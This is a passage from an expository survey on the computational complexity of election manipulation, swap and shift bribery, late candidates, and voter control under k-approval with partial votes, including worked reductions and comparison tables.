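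Suppose the exact-cover problem has a solution. The q ballots of the teams in it each approve y and two of x, z₁ and z₂, which uses 2q of the 2q + 1 points that x, z₁ and z₂ can take. The manipulator approves c and d, and her third approval must go to the one candidate who still has room. That candidate is z₁ in one viable completion and z₂ in another, so no single ballot works in both. If the exact-cover problem has no solution, c cannot win in any completion, so every ballot counts as an opportunistic manipulation because there is no viable completion in which it could fail. An opportunistic manipulation therefore exists exactly when the exact-cover problem has no solution, which makes deciding whether one exists coNP-hard.

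Each partial vote in this proof has at most 15 undetermined pairs. The construction requires k to be at least 3 because a ballot must be able to drop three members at once, so the theorem does not cover 2-approval.

### Ballots that never do worse than a sincere vote

A voter might care about more than whether c wins. In *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011) consider a single voter who ranks all the candidates and wants to be sure that lying will not backfire. A dominating manipulation is a ballot that never gives her a worse result than her sincere ballot, however the others vote, and sometimes gives her a better one.

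Whether a manipulator has reason to lie depends heavily on what she knows about the other votes. If she knows nothing, no positional scoring rule, including k-approval, allows a dominating manipulation when there are m candidates and at least 6(m − 2) other voters. With five candidates, 18 other voters are enough. If she knows only who is currently winning, she still has no reason to lie under plurality. But if she learns the current scores, she may find that her favourite is too far behind to win and vote for someone else who can.

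When a manipulator knows the other votes only partially, deciding whether she has a dominating manipulation is NP-hard under Borda, even if each ballot has at most four undetermined pairs. Under plurality and veto, the problem takes polynomial time. The hardness theorems for scoring rules require several drops in the scoring vector, as did the first hardness proof for possible winners. The k-approval vector has only one, so the theorems do not cover the k-approval rules between plurality and veto.

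Conitzer and colleagues show the link to possible winners with a voter who ranks w first, c second and d third, and who considers swapping c and d. Given the other ballots, c can win only through a tie with w that is broken in c's favour. In that case the swap takes a point from c, so w wins instead, which the voter prefers. In every other completion the swap does not change the winner, because d is too weak to win. Swapping therefore dominates voting sincerely exactly when c is a possible winner.

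### Does the hardness protect elections?

Under k-approval, manipulators can quickly find a winning plan if they know every ballot, or if some plan wins whatever the unknown votes are. Finding a plan can be hard when their success depends on how the unknown votes turn out.

Even then, a manipulator may not need to solve the hard problem. In the reduction to weak manipulation, she can see at once that she should approve c and the unused dummy. In the opportunistic proof, she can approve c, d and z₁, which makes c win in some completion if c can win at all. In the Borda proof, swapping c and d never hurts. In each case, the hard part is predicting whether the ballot can change the result, and she can cast it without knowing. A prediction is more valuable when manipulation requires giving something up, such as a point for another candidate she likes.

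NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (Walsh, 2010) reports experiments with single transferable vote, the elimination rule used in the Alaskan election, and veto with weighted votes, both of which are hard to manipulate in theory. The elections included uniformly random votes, several kinds of correlated votes and samples from real voting records. Almost every one of many millions of elections was either easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe from manipulation.

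Walsh did not test partial votes under k-approval. However, weak manipulation is a possible-winner problem, so the methods of Chakraborty and colleagues apply to it directly. Those methods worked well under 2-approval on elections that were mostly artificial.

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that under any reasonable rule with three candidates, a random voter who casts a random false ballot has a non-negligible chance of getting a better outcome than by voting honestly. This has no direct bearing on computational hardness, because with three candidates a voter has only six possible ballots and can try them all.

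Some researchers still count hardness as a barrier to manipulation. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) argues that worst-case hardness is a natural first step, since asking how often a problem is hard is pointless if a fast algorithm always solves it. It adds that in many applications the manipulators are software agents that lack human intuition and the computing power to solve NP-hard problems. The second argument is weaker, because such an agent can run an integer-programming solver.

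*Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008) disputes some of the evidence that manipulation is easy on average. Procaccia and Rosenschein had proposed a class of probability distributions, called junta distributions, for testing whether a heuristic usually works. The paper shows that, under the basic definition of a junta distribution, many NP-complete problems have a heuristic that passes this test for some such distribution. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that a problem is easy in practice.

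Polynomial-time heuristics for NP-hard problems probably cannot be almost perfect. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) explains that if any NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time heuristic that errs on only polynomially many inputs of each length, then P = NP. Buhrman and Hitchcock showed that even a polynomial-time heuristic with subexponentially many errors can exist only if NP/poly contains coNP, which is unlikely. Subexponentially many means fewer than 2^(n^ε) inputs of length n for every ε above zero, once n is large enough. Based on these theorems, *X THEN X* (2013), on manipulating runoff elections, treats NP-completeness as strong evidence against fast algorithms and against heuristics with so few errors. It also acknowledges that heuristics for election problems often do very well.

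These two positions are compatible, because a heuristic can make too many errors for the theorems to rule it out and still be right on almost all inputs. Hemaspaandra and Williams illustrate this with padding. We can take any NP-hard problem and require each input to end in a long string of ones, which turns a 100-bit input into one of 10,102 bits. The new problem is still NP-hard, but at most 2^100 of the 2^10,102 strings of that length have the right form, so an algorithm that always answers no is wrong on a negligible share of them. The theorems' error bounds also give every input equal weight, while manipulators care only about the elections they face.

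Dey and colleagues defend computational hardness as a barrier to manipulation on different grounds. They argue that the problem with partial votes is more realistic because manipulators rarely know every ballot, and that it can be hard even when very little information is missing. Hardness may therefore still protect rules such as k-approval, which are easy to manipulate when every ballot is known. But these are also worst-case results, and Dey and colleagues leave the average case to future work.

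Conitzer and colleagues see more promise in limiting what voters can learn about one another's ballots. For most of the rules they study, hiding a little of this information makes finding a dominating manipulation NP-hard. If all of it is hidden and there are enough voters, no dominating manipulation exists, so a faster computer or a better heuristic does not help. Under plurality and veto, where finding one is easy even with partial votes, they warn that revealing some of the voters' preferences, even by accident, may encourage strategic voting.

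## How is the hardness carried over to bribery and control?

Manipulators fill in their own ballots, whereas a briber pays other voters to change theirs. In control, an organiser, usually called the chair, changes who votes or which candidates stand. A briber may face complete rankings from every voter, so there are no missing preferences for a hardness proof to use. The prices that voters charge connect the possible-winner problem to bribery.

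### Paying for swaps

Early models of bribery let the briber pay a voter once and then rewrite the whole ballot. In *Swap Bribery*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009) made the price depend on how much the ballot changes. The briber buys swaps of two candidates who are currently next to each other on a ballot, and each voter sets a price for each pair of candidates. The swap-bribery problem is to decide whether the briber can make c win, possibly in a tie, within a given budget. Elkind and colleagues note that the model also describes legal campaigning, where a candidate spends money to persuade particular groups of voters.

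The cheapest way for the briber to turn one ranking into another is to swap, exactly once, each pair whose order differs between the two. Each of these pairs must be swapped at some point, and no other swaps are needed. As long as the rankings differ, some two neighbours in the current one are in the wrong order, since otherwise the whole ranking would be correct. Swapping these neighbours corrects one pair and leaves the order of all other pairs unchanged. The total price is therefore the sum of the prices of the differing pairs.

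Elkind and colleagues use this fact to translate any possible-winner election into a swap-bribery election:

1. Replace each partial vote with any one of its completions.
2. Let the voter charge nothing for swapping an undetermined pair.
3. Let the voter charge 1 for swapping any other pair.
4. Give the briber a budget of zero.

With no money, the briber can turn the starting ranking into another one exactly when the two differ only on undetermined pairs. The rankings the briber can reach are therefore exactly the completions of the partial vote, whichever completion we start from. So the briber can make c win without spending anything exactly when c is a possible winner.

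The earlier five-vote election shows how this works. Its complete votes approve {c, a}, {c, b} and {d, e}, and its two partial votes each rank a above b, d above e, and all four above c. We complete both partial votes as a, b, d, e, c to get the briber's starting ballots. Swapping a or b with d or e is free on these two ballots, and every other swap costs 1. The table shows what happens when the briber makes four free swaps on one of these ballots.

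| Swap | Ranking afterwards | Points for a, b, c, d, e |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | a, b, d, e, c | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| b and d | a, d, b, e, c | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| a and d | d, a, b, e, c | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| b and e | d, a, e, b, c | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| a and e | d, e, a, b, c | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Candidate a stays ahead of c until the last swap, which makes c a co-winner. If the briber then made the same four swaps on the other ballot, d and e would have three points each and c would lose again.

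The translation works for every voting rule, so swap bribery is at least as hard as the possible-winner problem under the same rule. Under k-approval, swap bribery is NP-complete for every constant k ≥ 2, even if each voter has only four free pairs, as in Xia and Conitzer's ballots.

Elkind and colleagues also gave a direct proof, which covers only k of 3 or more. It starts from the exact-cover problem about people and three-person teams. Each team's voter approves its three members and ranks three dummies just below them. Swapping the last member with the first dummy costs 1, and all other swaps between members and dummies are then free. The briber can therefore remove a whole team from the approved places for 1, and the budget pays for as many teams as an exact cover needs. This proof does not work for k = 2, because the ballot has no room for three members. Betzler and Dorn settled that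 case by proving the possible-winner problem hard for 2-approval. Plurality and veto remain easy, because the only prices that matter are those of putting each candidate first (for plurality) or last (for veto) on each ballot.

When some swaps are free, even approximating the cheapest bribe is hard. An algorithm that always found a bribe costing at most 100 times the minimum would have to find a free bribe whenever one existed, so it would solve the possible-winner problem. The same argument applies to any other factor, as Dorn and Schlotter (2010) note in *Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Swap Bribery*. They also translate swap bribery with a budget of zero into the possible-winner problem, by turning each ballot into a partial vote that keeps the order of every pair whose swap costs money, along with whatever follows by transitivity. The two problems are therefore equivalent when the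 budget is zero.

### When no swap is free

In swap bribery, a briber pays voters to swap adjacent candidates on their ballots. Dorn and Schlotter show that finding the cheapest successful bribery under k-approval takes polynomial time if every swap costs the same, even when k grows with the number of candidates. The minimum number of swaps needed to replace some approved candidates with others is the sum of the newcomers' positions minus the sum of the positions of the candidates they replace. For example, when k = 2, replacing a and b with d and e on the ballot a, b, d, e, c takes (3 + 4) − (1 + 2) = 4 swaps. The cost of each exchange therefore doesn't depend on the other exchanges on the ballot. For each possible final score of the preferred candidate c, a minimum-cost flow computation finds the cheapest bribery that keeps every rival at or below that score.

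A flow works here because no approval strictly depends on another. In the possible-winner version, the partial vote cannot approve b without a, but a briber who pays for each swap can have {b, d} approved for two swaps, or {a, d} for one. If the first complete vote in the example is c, a, e, b, d, the briber can make c a co-winner with two swaps, a with e on that ballot and b with d on one of the others. All five candidates then finish with two points.

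If every price lies between 1 and δ, running the same algorithm as if all prices were equal finds a bribe that costs at most δ times the minimum.

Finding the exact minimum cost becomes hard as soon as there are two different prices, however close they are. Dorn and Schlotter prove that swap bribery under 2-approval is NP-complete when every swap costs either 1 or 1 + ε, for any ε above zero. They reduce from the Multicoloured Clique problem. Their main ballots have the familiar form with a, b, d and e on top. Swapping a with b, or d with e, costs 1 + ε, and the other four swaps among them cost 1. The briber can replace {a, b} with {d, e} for exactly 4. To replace only a with d, the briber must first move a below b, which costs the extra ε.

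The budget equals the smallest number of swaps a solution needs, which is h³ + 10h² for a clique of h vertices, or 117 when h is 3, and it cannot cover even one surcharge. So a can lose its place to d only if b loses its place to e, and the higher price enforces the order that a partial vote would have fixed. The proof needs at most four swaps on any ballot, and all voters charge the same price for swapping the same two candidates. It extends to every larger constant k and also shows that, under a standard assumption, the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in the budget.

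Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, prove that swap bribery under k-approval is NP-complete for every fixed k of 2 or more, even when each voter's prices depend only on the places involved and not on the candidates. Such a voter might charge a lot for moving her favourite and little for changes near the bottom of her ballot.

Koutecký and colleagues also study very large electorates, where a briber can split each group of identical voters in any proportion. Swap bribery under k-approval then takes polynomial time for every constant k, whatever the prices. The election that Xia and Conitzer build from a logical formula shows why splitting matters. As noted earlier, c can always win there if ballots may give out fractions of points. Six copies of each ballot can divide the points in those proportions, so c can then win whether or not the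 formula can be true. With ordinary electorates, the problem is hard for constant k because a single voter cannot be split. The running time of the polynomial-time method still grows quickly with k, and Koutecký and colleagues show that, under the same standard assumption, no algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable in k.

In shift bribery, the briber can pay only to move c up, a restriction that a campaign might adopt if it considered it unethical to spend money promoting anyone else. Elkind and colleagues show that this problem can be solved in polynomial time under k-approval for every k. On a ballot that does not approve c, the only purchase worth considering lifts c to place k, which gives c a point and takes one from the candidate who was there. Under Borda, shift bribery is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm finds a bribe that costs at most twice the minimum.

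Bribery with a budget can also be hard where the possible-winner problem is easy. With a single partial vote, the possible-winner problem takes little more than counting, but Elkind and colleagues prove that bribing a single voter is NP-complete when k is part of the input. They reduce from a problem about two groups of N people, some of whom know people in the other group. The problem is to decide whether we can pick K people from each group so that everyone picked from one group knows everyone picked from the other.

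The voter ranks the first group, then the second, then c, and k is N + 1. The budget is N − K. Moving c past someone in the first group is free, and moving c past someone in the second costs 1. Swapping a member of the first group with a member of the second is free if they know each other and costs more than the budget otherwise. To be approved, c must pass at least N of the 2N people, and the briber can pay for c to pass at most N − K people in the second group. So at least K people from the first group end up below c, and at least K from the second stay above c. The first group started above the second, so each of these people from the first group has changed places with each of those from the second. Each pair that changed places must know each other.

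### Candidates who join after the vote

A chair can also influence an election by adding candidates. Researchers usually assume that the chair already knows how every voter ranks the possible additions. In *New Candidates Welcome!*, Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues (2011) instead study late candidates, whom no voter has ranked yet, and ask whether c, one of the original candidates, can still win when a given number of them join. If a chair who knows the rankings can make c win by adding that many candidates, then c is a possible winner in this sense. The chair's plan therefore cannot work if c is not a possible winner, but it may still fail if c is one.

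Newcomers can only take points away from the original candidates. We may assume that c keeps all s of its points, so each newcomer can take at most s points without beating c.

With one newcomer, the problem can be solved by counting. Putting the newcomer at the top of a ballot takes a point only from the candidate in place k. So c is a possible co-winner exactly when every rival who leads c by g points is in place k on at least g ballots, and these leads add up to at most s.

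Under 2-approval, it takes two newcomers to push the first-place candidate on a ballot out of the approved positions, and they push out the second-place candidate too. If the second-place candidate did not need to lose a point, one of the newcomers' points is wasted. Chevaleyre and colleagues avoid this waste by using a network flow to find ballots on which both approved candidates have to lose a point. Their algorithm works for any number of newcomers.

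In the example, there are 19 voters and c has four points. Four rivals have seven, seven, eight and six points, so they must lose twelve in total to come down to c's score. Each newcomer can take at most four without beating c, so c needs at least three newcomers. Three are enough, because the algorithm finds a completion in which they take exactly those twelve points.

For larger k, two new candidates can still push out only the last two approved candidates on a ballot, and Chevaleyre and colleagues reduce this case to 2-approval. Three new candidates can push out three at once, which makes the problem NP-complete under 3-approval. The proof reduces from three-dimensional matching, which has three groups of t members each and a list of triples. For each triple (p, q, r), one ballot approves p, q and r in that order. Every other ballot that approves a member ranks that member first, followed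 by two dummies. Every member has t + 1 points and c has t, so each member must lose a point for c to win.

Each p is in first place on every ballot that approves her, so she loses a point only if all three newcomers go above her. Each of the t such members must lose a point, and no ballot approves two of them, so the newcomers must fill the top three places on at least t ballots. Since each newcomer can take at most t points, they fill these places on exactly t ballots and score nowhere else. The t members of each of the other two groups must lose their points on these same ballots. All t ballots must therefore belong to triples, and the triples must include everybody exactly once.

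Chevaleyre and colleagues extend the proof to larger k by putting a different dummy at the top of each ballot. They extend it to more newcomers by adding a new rival with twice c's score for each extra newcomer. This rival must lose s points, which uses up all the points the extra newcomer can take. So the problem is NP-complete whenever k and the number of newcomers are both constants of at least 3.

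The problem becomes easy again when there are very many newcomers. With k newcomers for each voter, we can fill the top k places of every ballot that does not approve c with newcomers who score nowhere else, so c is a possible co-winner exactly when at least one voter originally approved c. If the newcomers must be clones of existing candidates, however, each ballot has to rank a candidate and her clones next to each other. Chevaleyre and colleagues report that the problem is then hard for k above 1, even with no limit on the number of clones.

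Gaps left by late candidates affect voting rules differently from the blank ballots of manipulators, as this comparison from Chevaleyre and colleagues shows.

| Rule | Any partial votes | Late candidates | Complete and blank ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality and veto | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 2-approval | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| k-approval, constant k ≥ 3 | NP-complete | NP-complete from three newcomers | Polynomial time |
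| Borda | NP-complete | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

Under Borda, the best place for every newcomer is directly below c on every ballot. Each newcomer then adds a point to c's lead over a rival on every ballot that ranks c above that rival, and leaves the lead unchanged on the others. One calculation for each rival is therefore enough to decide whether c can win. Under k-approval, a newcomer below c helps only if it pushes a rival out of the approved places, so the best arrangement can differ from ballot to ballot.

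### Adding and deleting voters

In control by adding voters, the chair may register a limited number of people from a list of unregistered voters. In control by deleting voters, the chair may remove a limited number of registered voters. When the votes are complete, these problems have no missing preferences to fill in, and their hardness does not come from the possible-winner problem. Lin shows that adding voters under k-approval is easy for k up to 3 and NP-hard for k of 4 or more.

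The change between 3 and 4 comes from the number of rivals each added voter approves. Only voters who approve c are worth adding, and the chair should add as many of them as the limit allows, which fixes c's final score. Under 3-approval, each of these voters also approves two rivals, so we can treat the rivals as points and the voters as edges joining them. The chair then needs a given number of edges, with a limit on how many meet at each point, which matching algorithms can find quickly. Under 4-approval, each added voter approves three rivals, so the chair has to choose triples, as in three-dimensional matching.

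When deleting voters, the chair should remove only those who do not approve c. Each of them approves two rivals under 2-approval, so the chair is again choosing edges, and three rivals under 3-approval. Lin finds deletion easy for k = 2, and Koutecký and colleagues list it as NP-hard from k = 3. Deleting voters becomes the easier problem when each voter approves all but z candidates. Lin shows that adding voters is then easy for z up to 2 and deleting them for z up to 3, because a voter worth adding leaves out z rivals, while one worth deleting leaves out c and only z − 1 rivals.

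In destructive control, the chair instead tries to stop c from winning. *Anyone but Him* shows that under approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like, it is hard to make c the only winner by adding or deleting voters but easy to prevent this. The difference resembles the one between possible and necessary winners, since a chair who wants to stop c can try the rivals one at a time.

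### Bribery and control with partial votes

A chair or briber who knows only partial votes can aim for success in some completion or in every completion. If one completion is enough, the possible-winner problem is the special case in which the chair may not add or delete anyone, or the briber may not pay anyone. Control and bribery are therefore NP-hard in this setting under k-approval for every constant k ≥ 2. Complete votes are also a special case, so control by adding voters remains hard for every k ≥ 4, even for types of partial vote that make the possible-winner problem easy.

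Erdélyi and Reger (2017) study control by adding and deleting voters in this sense. They show that, under every scoring rule, the chair can quickly find out whether c can be prevented from winning, which is more informative than the inherited hardness. The method for necessary winners suggests why, since the chair can take each rival in turn and add the voters whose ballots could give that rival the largest positive lead over c.

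When a chair or briber must succeed in every completion, checking whether the candidate already wins without any action is the necessary-winner problem, which is easy. Any hardness must therefore come from choosing whom to add, delete or bribe. Briskorn, Erdélyi and Reger (2016), in *Bribery in k-Approval and k-Veto Under Partial Information*, study a briber who may completely rewrite a limited number of ballots. With complete votes, this bribery problem is easy under plurality and 2-approval and NP-complete under k-approval for k ≥ 3. With partial votes, it is NP-complete even under plurality, where the possible-winner problem is easy.

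This can happen in a plurality election. Suppose a ballot ranks x, y and z above everyone else but leaves their order open. Any of the three could come first, so the briber must count the ballot as a possible point for each. Rewriting it in favour of c lowers the highest possible scores of three rivals, whereas rewriting a complete ballot lowers only one rival's. Now suppose there are 3q rivals, the briber may rewrite q ballots, and each rival's highest possible score is one more than the score c is guaranteed after gaining q points. The briber must then find q ballots whose top groups together include every rival, which is the exact-cover problem again.

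Choosing voters to add becomes harder in the same way. Reger (2016), in *Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information*, finds that the complexity doesn't change if only the registered voters' ballots are partial, because the chair needs only c's lowest score and each rival's highest score from them, and both are easy to compute. But if the ballots of the voters who could be added are partial, the problem becomes NP-complete under 2-approval and 3-approval, both of which are easy with complete votes. Under 2-approval, a voter who puts c first and leaves p, q and r unordered in the next three places might give her second point to any of them, so the chair must treat her like a voter who approves c, p, q and r under 4-approval. Under plurality, the chair adds only voters who are certain to put c first, so no rival can gain a point and the problem stays easy.

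All the ballots in these two examples are partitioned, so the possible-winner problem would be easy for them. A chair or briber who wants a guarantee faces a different difficulty, because a single open approval counts against several rivals at once. Other simple gaps in the ballots do not cause this difficulty. Briskorn and colleagues find that bribery under plurality and 2-approval remains easy when voters have ranked only their favourites, when some ballots are blank, and when all voters have left out the same late candidates. Reger finds the same for adding voters under 2-approval and 3-approval.
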